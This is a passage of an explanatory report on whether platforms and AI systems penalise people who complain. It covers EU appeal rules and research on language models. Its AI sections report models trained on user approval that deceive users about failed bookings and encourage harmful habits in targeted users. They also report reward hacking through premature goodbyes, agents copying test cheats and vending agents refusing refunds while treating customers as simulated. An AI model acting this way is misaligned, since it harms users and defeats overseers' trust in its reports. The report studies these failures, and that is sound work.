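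Andon's founders say in *Reality*, a Latent Space interview, that they use the same simple set-up for every model. Some models followed the instruction to seek profit without the same misconduct, so the instruction can't fully explain the refusals. Differences in how companies trained the models probably matter, but the test doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

The simulation's design may also make refusing refunds look more profitable than it would be in a real shop. Andon says that sales depend on factors such as weather, season, day of the week and price, but doesn't mention how the machine treated earlier customers. If refused customers keep buying as before, the machine doesn't need to pay refunds to keep them, which is the main commercial reason for paying refunds.

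Withholding a refund is also different from penalizing someone for asking. Bonnie had already lost her money when she bought the expired bar, and her complaint failed to get it back. The agent would have penalized her for complaining if it had then treated her worse than a customer who kept quiet, for example by charging her more for her next snack. Nobody has shown that any of these agents did so. Refunds reduced the balance they were prompted to maximize, and some of them avoided paying. The Retail Equation's warnings come closer to a penalty for complaining, because a shopper can lose her next refund over her history of returns, whatever the merits of that claim.

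Some models also seem to detect that the customers aren't real. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because customers are "part of the simulation anyway." Its successor, Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, recalled the paper about the benchmark and treated customers' complaints as exam questions, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A model that treats a complaint as a test might be more or less generous to a real customer than to a simulated one, and the final balance doesn't show which.

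## Users who appeal or report on social platforms

Some users of social platforms appeal when a platform removes their post or closes their account. Others object when it leaves up a post they reported. The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives both groups a right to complain, but it also requires platforms to stop handling complaints from people who misuse that right. To do this, a platform has to track who complains and how often they are right.

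### From a removal to an appeal

On Facebook, software makes most of the first moderation decisions. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company's AI typically leaves a post alone, shows it to fewer people or removes it, and passes some posts to human reviewers. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically.

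The text of the act, published by the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform for free. She can also go to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions are not binding, or to a court. People who report a post have the same rights if the platform leaves it up.

Under Article 20, platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means," and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The article doesn't specify how much of the work a person has to do. In those six months Facebook received about 8 million complaints about removed posts, closed accounts and unsuccessful reports, or 44,000 a day. The median time to decide a complaint at Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, but that figure doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed the complaints.

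In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process fell short of the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports that Meta denies breaking the law.

A removal can leave a strike on an account's record, and strikes can lead to suspension. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies, describes a Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech. The user disputed the suspension in March 2025. The centre received the post in May, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike. TikTok did so, but the strike had stayed on the account until then.

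An appeal adds the complaint and its result to the platform's data. Meta also trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms a removal may be giving the software a false example. But appeals can also improve the software. Meta tracks how many users appeal decisions by its automated tools and how many win, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal.

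### How often appeals succeed

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Meta's figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025 vary widely by type of complaint:

| Complaint about | Complaints | Decisions changed | Share |
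|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| A closed account | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 23% |
| A reported post that Facebook left up | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 10% |
| A reported ad or other business content that Facebook left up | 306,193 | 803 | 0.3% |

People tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so these figures are not error rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, which implies that roughly 9% of enforcement actions were mistakes.

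An appeal's success also depends on which rule the user was accused of breaking. Facebook restored the content in 55% of appeals over nudity but only 12% of those over hateful conduct. On average, a photographer of nudes will therefore have a much better record of appeals than someone who writes about racism. A system that scored users on their past appeals would penalize people for their subject unless it adjusted for this difference.

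Out-of-court bodies side with users more often. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its scope. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases, most of them about suspended accounts, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were eligible, but the centre had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those it reviewed. A default decision is only a formal win, since nobody independent has reviewed the content and the platform doesn't have to restore the account.

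### Facebook's score for people who flag posts

In August 2018 the Washington Post reported that Facebook was giving users a reputation score between zero and one. The story, which the South China Morning Post also ran as *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, said that Facebook had developed the score over the previous year because some people were falsely reporting items as untrue. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) relates that Tessa Lyons, the manager in charge of fighting misinformation, told the Post that the score was one of several tools for judging risk. Facebook called the story misleading and said it had no "unified score" of users' overall trustworthiness. Both accounts could be true if the score measured only how reliably people flagged false news.

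TechRadar's *Facebook is using a reliability score to stamp out trolls* describes the problem Facebook was trying to solve, "brigading," in which organized groups flag posts to get them suppressed. Enough flags could reduce a post's visibility whether or not they were justified. Facebook used the score as one of many signals for deciding which flagged posts its fact-checkers should see first. If a user repeatedly flagged accurate stories as false, their score would fall toward zero.

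Users could not see their scores, and the formula is not public. People who report often could score much lower if it counts unchecked flags against them. Suppose a user flags 100 posts, 80 of which are false. The fact-checkers have time to check only 20 and confirm that 16 are false. Her score is 0.8 if the formula divides confirmed flags by posts checked, but 0.16 if it divides them by all the posts she flagged. Under the second formula, someone who flagged two false posts and had both checked would score 1. Her score would be low mainly because the fact-checkers didn't have time to check most of her flags. Her flags would then move down the queue, fact-checkers would see fewer of them, and her score would fall further.

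Outside fact-checkers gave Facebook an independent standard, but for most other reports, such as those about hate speech, the platform itself decides whether the reporter was right. Appeals Centre Europe handles many disputes from campaign groups that report posts in bulk. It sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed, with the Media Diversity Institute Global in 67% and with the Polish group NEVER AGAIN in 64%. All of these disputes were about posts that a platform had left up, so a score based on the platforms' own decisions would count the groups as wrong every time. The centre's rulings wouldn't correct such a score, because the centre made more than 1,000 decisions for these groups and knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. The groups may bring only their strongest cases, and there is no evidence that platforms score them, but their results show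 how a frequent reporter could usually be right and still score poorly.

It is unclear whether Facebook or its competitors score individual reporters today. Meta's 2025 report says its technology orders posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. That description doesn't mention rating reporters, although a reporter's history could be used to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule.

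The DSA lets national regulators name expert organizations as "trusted flaggers," whose reports platforms must handle first. In the first half of 2025, 79% of the 401 notices trusted flaggers sent to Facebook led to a removal, while 19% of ordinary users' notices led to a removal or a block. Another 339 trusted-flagger notices, which Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram, led to no action. If a platform thinks a trusted flagger is sending too many bad notices, it has to explain this to the regulator, and the organization can respond before it loses its status. Individuals can't apply, so a person who reports often and accurately doesn't get priority or this chance to respond.

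In 2018 Columbia Journalism Review asked whether Facebook's rating would also affect how widely the platform showed a user's own posts. If it did, a user who reported other people's posts could lose part of her audience. Facebook's public description covered only how it handled flags.

### Suspending people who complain too often

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing reports and complaints, for a reasonable period, from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Without some rule like this, a few people with automated tools could swamp the reviewers and delay everyone else's appeals.

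The law has several safeguards that make it much better than Fooderise's three-complaint rule. A complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without substantive analysis, so losing an appeal is not enough. The platform must warn the person first and explain how to challenge the suspension. It must judge each case on the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the total, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intention. It must also publish its policy, with examples, and the number of suspensions.

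The platform is judging complaints about its own decisions, and it will get some of them wrong. Suppose a user appeals 20 removals in a year and is right every time, but reviewers wrongly reject 30% of her appeals. If the platform carelessly treated every rejection as an unfounded complaint and suspended people after five rejections, she would have a 76% chance of suspension. If it suspended only people who lost more than half of their appeals, her chance would fall to 2%. So it matters that Article 23 refers to the share of complaints that are unfounded as well as the number.

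The second rule works only if reviewers make mistakes at about the same rate for everyone. If she writes in a dialect they misread, and they wrongly reject 70% of her appeals, her chance of suspension under that rule is 95%. Her share of failed appeals would then mostly measure how badly the platform understands her. During the suspension, the platform would process none of her complaints, so it would find no mistakes that could improve her record. She could still appeal to an out-of-court body, but Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and platforms can ignore its decisions.

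A platform that applied the layperson test properly would avoid most of this. The risk is greater if the platform's software uses past rejections to guess which complaints are unfounded, because platforms reject about 70% of appeals. Mistakes with forms could also mislead such software. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that Tumblr, a blogging platform, classed 159 of the 161 appeals it received from reporters in the first half of 2025 as invalid. According to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, "invalid" covers people who used the appeal form without contesting an earlier decision, for example to file a new report. Automattic counts these separately from rejected appeals, but a cruder system could count all 159 as baseless complaints.

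The safeguards apply to suspensions, and the act lets platforms take other measures against misuse under their terms. If a platform quietly put a user's complaints at the back of the queue, she might get no warning, and the published count of suspensions wouldn't include her. Article 20 still requires the platform to handle complaints in a timely and non-discriminatory way, but she would have to notice the delay before she could object.

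Article 23 also makes it harder to keep complaints out of the data, because a platform needs a history of someone's complaints to work out what share were unfounded. Nothing suggests that platforms feed this history into the systems that rank or remove posts. If they did, those systems could identify people who complain directly, without a proxy.

### Angry messages and dialect

People often get angry when a platform removes a harmless post. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories such as "toxic" and "acceptable," can label angry writing as abuse. Anger could therefore act as a proxy for appealing.

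Suppose no messages are abusive, but a classifier wrongly flags 2% of calm ones and 20% of angry ones. If half the messages from people contesting a removal are angry, it flags 11% of that group's messages. If only 5% of everyone else's messages are angry, it flags 2.9% of theirs. The classifier therefore flags complainants' messages almost four times as often, and each flag could lead to another removal for them to appeal.

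The extra flags would probably be a side effect under Prince and Schwarcz's test, because anger presumably helps predict abuse whether or not the writer is appealing.

If the Commission is right that Facebook users can't add an explanation to an appeal, the appeal itself may be safe from this error because it contains no angry words to misread. Users would express their anger in posts and comments about the removal, and Meta's classifiers check those too.

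The best evidence that classifiers misread tone comes from research on dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this work. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the data, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year with all five Twitter data sets they tried. In a study of drag queens' accounts, many scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists because the software treated friendly mock insults as real ones.

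If dialect doubled both error rates in the example above, the classifier would flag 22% of the messages from complainants who wrote in that dialect. No study described here tested appeals, though, and one result suggests that swearing alone may not be the problem. In a 2021 test, four models classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The profanity included praise for a great idea. The models might do worse on a furious message to a moderator, which is closer to real abuse.

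Newer systems still make these mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current language models built for moderation, in 11 languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the speakers' accuracy in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a moderation company with an interest in showing that existing tools fall short, but they used public test sets and open systems that others can check.

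They also found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated if researchers count only the harmless posts it flags. A system that rarely flags posts in a language will flag few harmless ones, but it will also miss abuse. Speakers of that language may then have to report abuse more often, and appeal more often when the platform leaves it up.

Meta publishes a rough measure of such differences. Facebook later reversed 5.9% of the automated actions it took on posts in Slovenian in the first half of 2025, compared with 10.7% in English and 24.7% in Maltese. A high figure could mean that the software makes more mistakes in that language, that its speakers appeal more often, or that they get better reviewers.

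Dialect also affects reward models, which companies use to score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream English, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text. If a company used such a model to judge how reasonable an appeal sounded, the model could rate the same argument lower because of its dialect.

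### Treatment after an appeal

No published study appears to have measured whether platforms treat users worse after they appeal. The figures on reversals cover only the disputed post or account, so they don't show how platforms treated the user's later posts.

The EU's official database can't fill this gap. Article 24 of the Digital Services Act bars platforms from including personal data in the statements of reasons they must submit, so outsiders can't follow an account over time. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, new standardized reports, first due in February 2026, give figures by type of content, country and month. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) includes a file named "appeals and recidivism," but the act requires only totals for appeals and for suspensions over misuse. Researchers can request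 public data, such as likes and comments, but it doesn't reveal who appealed.

A study would need these records from a platform:

- a code that links all decisions about the same account without identifying the user
- the date and result of each removal, report and appeal
- later removals, suspensions and reductions in reach, and how long the user waited for answers
- any score the platform gave the user for reliability or misuse
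- a sample of later posts that independent reviewers could judge without knowing who had appealed

The last item is needed because people may change how they post after losing an appeal. If a user's next posts are angrier and break the rules, more removals don't show that the platform is penalizing her for the appeal. Comparing people who appeal with all other users would also be misleading, since everyone who appeals a removal has already had a post removed and may be more likely to lose another. An event study could instead compare them with users who had similar posts removed at about the same time and didn't appeal.

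## Language models trained on user approval

Outsiders can seldom follow how a platform treats someone after an appeal. Researchers who train a language model on simulated users can follow how it treats each user, because they decide in advance which users will object to what. In the main experiment of this kind, a model learned to tell from context which users would approve of bad treatment, and those were the users it treated badly.

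### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

AI companies have mostly trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but ratings from users are free and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where training on them can lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. They then repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

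1. The model answered simulated users, whose situations another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

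They did this separately for four tasks.

| Task | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage habits such as gambling, drinking and theft |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error | To hide the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky first step | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers and push the user to go ahead |
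| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first all the users gave feedback the researchers call gameable, meaning that harmful treatment could win their approval. Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. Nobody had shown the model such replies. Its answers varied slightly by chance, and training reinforced the ones that scored well.

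### Finding the 2%

Many people in therapy would rate honest advice above encouragement, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated therapy users into a gameable group and a group that gave good ratings to good advice. Each user had a short profile, and gameable users' profiles described traits such as following suggestions without question. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

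The gain in average rating from treating gameable users differently can be very small. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it prefers gets 8.02, only 0.1 more than giving everyone honest advice.

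Selecting the extremes probably makes such a small gain easier to find. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users. If all three happened to get encouragement and gave it top ratings, they would fill three of the ten thumbs-up places, so 2% of the users would supply 30% of the examples of success.

A profile that calls someone gullible is an obvious cue, so the researchers also tried subtler ones, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one test the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color. The model learned to tell the gameable users, who liked red, from the others, who liked blue, and did so faster than it had learned to use the character descriptions. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

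Favorite color had become a proxy for whether a user was gameable, and a developer who wanted to stop the model from identifying such users would be unlikely to think of deleting it.

In another test, all users started with the same information, so the model could tell them apart only by how they talked. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with other users. About one in five of the people it harmed (20 of every 95) would therefore have preferred good advice.

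Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A chatbot that learns from its users receives their messages and sometimes a stored history too.

### Why objecting helped in this experiment

The users who would have rated harmful encouragement badly got good advice. Their readiness to object protected them, as it protected the likely complainant in the earlier cost example when the firm couldn't drop anyone. The therapy model couldn't end the conversation, choose its users or pass a difficult user to somebody else. It could only reply, and the user then rated the reply, so its only way to avoid a bad rating was to say something the user would like.

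The experiment therefore supports one step in the argument for learned retaliation, namely that training can teach a system to tell people apart by the feedback they will give. It doesn't show that complainants are worse off, and its evidence indicates that the people at risk are those who don't complain.

As in the cost example, this could reverse if the system could drop people, for instance by ending a conversation before the user rated it.

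A change in the objective could also make the model treat complainers worse instead of better, even if it had to answer everyone. Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1, a thumbs down as −1 and no rating as 0. With a demanding user, a curt reply averages −0.2 and a thorough one −0.1. With an easygoing user, a curt reply averages 0.05 and a thorough one 0.25. Being thorough therefore raises the score by 0.1 with the demanding user and by 0.2 with the easygoing one. If the developer deducts 0.15 for the time a thorough reply takes, the model scores highest by being thorough with the easygoing user and curt with the demanding one. How the model treats people therefore depends less on how often they complain than on how much their complaints would fall if they were treated better. A system with an objective like this would neglect people who complain no matter what it does, including people whose problem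 it can't fix.

### The failed booking

In the booking task, a user asked the model to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event tickets. The model's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, and the model learned three ways to avoid telling them. It said the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as though nothing had happened, or questioned whether the user should book at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

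The third tactic comes closest to a penalty for complaining, since a user who gives up the trip has no failed booking to complain about. But the model used it because the tool had failed, and the study doesn't show that the model discouraged likely complainants more than other users.

Users who believed the lie gave good ratings, so only those who found out and objected could have corrected the model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes the same problem with other, smaller models, which handled simulated customer-service requests by day and trained each night on conversations in which the customer seemed satisfied. The customers couldn't see the company's database and often sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the model had not completed the task.

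About 80% of the conversations the models learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on new airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. Copies trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded improved from 28% to 35% on those tasks, but got worse at other kinds of requests. Kongsilp ran only three copies of each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In a separate shopping test, the simulated customers did know whether they had got the right product. When a customer objected, the model tried again, using the objection as a hint. Most of the damage came from customers who were polite about failure. In one experiment, three of five models stopped completing purchases after one night of training that included one to three cases where a shopper gave up and warmly thanked the model for trying. Here too, people who complained openly got better service, although Kongsilp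 had designed the second attempt and the model hadn't learned to offer it.

### Remedies that backfired and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model still scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

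The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that turned the removed conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder for a filter to recognize than a false claim, because raising doubts about the weather can look like helpful advice. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline examples that passed.

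The standard tests missed the behavior because they didn't contain the cues that set it off. The researchers ran two tests for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, and one for toxic language. Models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's, because the model behaves normally with users who don't look like the 2%, and a general test contains few who do.

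When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the replies, so reading it didn't settle the matter either.

### How far the result reaches

The Williams experiments involved no real people; another language model was instructed to act as the gameable users. The researchers argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to react this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' approval led models to mislead real people, though in lower-stakes tasks. That study supports the idea that models learn to exploit approval, but it didn't test whether they distinguish gameable real users from others.

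The model also learned from favorite colors and from conversation alone, so the written traits are less of a problem than they appear. They may still exaggerate how strongly a model would react to real users. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that language models treat groups more unequally when a prompt states a person's group than when they have to infer it from cues such as a name.

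The main model was small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers found similar harm with versions of Google's Gemma 2 that had up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one model. It remains uncertain how the much larger models that companies now sell would respond to the same training.

The conversations also had only one or two replies from the model. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could learn to wear down a dissatisfied customer over several weeks.

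### Goodbyes at Meta

Meta has trained models on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to a reply and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to score replies by how likely they were to get a heart. They then trained a chatbot to raise that score along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

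They compared three versions on live traffic, with at least a million user messages each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The helpfulness score dropped by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the strongest. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

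The model's goodbyes were an example of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations before the user had finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that training on approval can teach a model to end conversations, which is one way to drop a demanding user. But the model learned to end them from farewells that people had liked, and it did so most often when a message was unclear. Han and colleagues don't report that dissatisfied users got more goodbyes.

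In one example, a user says the day is going badly. The original reply asks what is on the user's mind. The reply that the reward model scored higher omits that question and lists places to get help. The team chose this pair because the scores differed widely, so it illustrates what the reward model scored higher but not how often users got such replies.

Their reward model also gave some correct refusals low scores, because people seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data made little difference, and the team relied on the separate safety score to compensate. This bias is against a kind of answer, not the person who asked.

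### When the reward model scores the conversation

A later Meta report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes a bias that does concern the person. It covers 15 versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some of Meta's reward models predicted users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation.

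These models had learned shortcuts. Romantic role-play and image requests drew different proportions of good and bad ratings, so a model could predict the rating from the type of conversation without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. A user who is already annoyed will probably rate the next reply badly. Annoyance therefore helps predict the rating, but it isn't evidence that the reply is poor.

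Whether such a bias harms annoyed users depends on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose earlier annoyance takes 3 points off any reply.

| Reply | Score with a calm user | Score with an annoyed user |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | 4 |
| Poor | 4 | 1 |

If training compares several replies to the same message, as Meta's later reinforcement learning did, the 3 points cancel out, and a good reply to the annoyed user still beats a poor one by 3. If training instead pools all conversations and picks the best and worst, as Williams and colleagues did, a good reply to an annoyed user ranks no higher than a poor reply to a calm one. The good reply could even end up among the thumbs-down examples, and the model would learn to avoid it.

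A minimum score can also leave a model with less training on conversations with annoyed users. For part of its training data, Meta generated several replies to a message and kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 5, no reply to the annoyed user would qualify. Meta used the predictions of users' reactions as extra scores when ranking these replies, but it is unclear whether they also counted toward the threshold. Nie and colleagues describe the bias but don't say how annoyed users fared.

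The same bias can give a group too much weight. When the team tried choosing low-scoring conversations for extra training, romantic and other role-play appeared four times as often as it should have. Longer conversations got lower scores, whether or not the replies were worse.

Meta decided not to use the reaction models directly as the target of reinforcement learning, partly because of these shortcuts. It had also seen engagement fall after too much optimization. Its reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual, but active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less.

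Discounting annoyed users also discards useful information. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that people usually gave feedback because an answer was unsatisfactory, and less often because a model had refused a request. In one of its two data sets, the prompts that led to negative feedback were slightly more toxic than others, which is enough for a model to start associating complaints with abuse.

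In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such feedback helps. They inserted errors into good answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the smaller model's success rate from 43% to 78% and the larger one's from 86% to 96%. In cases where the larger model fixed the error only when it had the comment, a language model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. A company that lets such a judge decide whether complaints are useful may wrongly conclude that many of them are worthless.

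### Cheating that spreads between agents

A bad habit can spread without training if AI agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on released models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

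When agents running one model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that later saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

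Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating if other agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been accepted. In a team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% if the record had left the cheat unlabeled.

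A team of AI customer-service agents could be vulnerable in the same way. If one agent discovered that talking people out of refund claims improved its score, the others might copy the tactic from a shared record of successful cases. Nobody has tested this, and Vaid's tasks all involved code. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

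The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it refused refunds in the vending simulation, so good conduct in a programming test is weak evidence about how a model will treat customers.

### Tests with rude and dissatisfied users

Several studies have tested whether language models give worse answers to rude people. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They varied the politeness of both the prompt and the earlier conversation, and scored each reply on eight qualities, such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, and rude ones lowered it, but the effect varied by language and model. Spanish prompts worked best when assertive, and Meta's Llama 3 was the most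 sensitive to tone.

Mehta and colleagues also summarize earlier studies with conflicting findings on how rudeness affects chatbots' answers. Quan and Chen found that ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. In 18,000 simulated conversations about cooking, Elsweiler and colleagues found that impolite users got wordy answers that conveyed information less efficiently.

These studies suggest that an angry complainant may get somewhat worse help from some models, but not that complaining itself causes it, because a rude request is not a complaint and many complaints are polite. Imitation could produce part of the effect without any training on approval, since language models tend to copy the style of the conversation so far. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but their chatbot still used more of them as training continued, because it was copying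 and amplifying those in earlier messages.

Ordinary chat logs are a poor substitute for such experiments. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found 13 times as much user hostility toward some models as toward others, mainly because the models attracted different people. Users were also more likely to be hostile just after a model had apologized. Models often apologize when something has already gone wrong, so the apology may not have provoked the hostility. A developer who trained a model to reduce hostility might still teach it to apologize less, which would leave people with justified complaints worse off.

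Instructions can matter as much as training. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested how AI agents handle customers' requests when a retailer's policy is ambiguous. With every model, agents given a "direct" persona refused the most requests, and those given a "very helpful" one refused the fewest. A company could therefore make its agent much stricter with people who ask for refunds by changing a few words in the prompt.

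A complaint stored in a model's memory can affect later conversations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) had five Claude models write notes about users and then judge the users' work. Some users had asked for kindness after a painful event. Others were frustrated because false reassurance had let their mistakes through, as when someone approved a report without checking it. The study found that such memories could make models too flattering or too critical. A user who once complained about empty praise might therefore have later work judged more harshly than it deserves. The model would be overapplying the user's request, and the user might never connect the harsher judgment with the old complaint.

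## Retaliation law when no one intended it

Several US laws forbid companies from punishing people for contesting certain decisions, and legislators wrote most of them with a resentful manager in mind. Whether they also apply when an AI system ranks people without any motive depends mainly on what "because" means in these laws and on who must have known about the complaint. European law relies less on motive, but much of it is not yet in force.

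### What a worker has to prove under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against job discrimination. Its retaliation clause forbids employers from discriminating against employees or applicants because they opposed a practice the law bans, filed a charge or took part in a proceeding. A worker who sues must show that she did one of these things, that the employer took a "materially adverse" action against her, and that her conduct caused the employer's action.

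Suppose a warehouse worker tells human resources that her supervisor gives the best shifts to men. Worried about her income, she starts checking her earnings page several times a day. The company's scheduling software has no record of complaints, but like the software at the hypothetical firm described earlier, it gives lower ratings to people who open that page often. Her hours fall from 30 a week to 20.

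Title VII protects her complaint if she reasonably believed she was describing unlawful discrimination, even if she was wrong. It would not protect a complaint about a payroll error, although federal wage law protects complaints about unpaid overtime or the minimum wage. Title VII also does not cover independent contractors, including many delivery riders.

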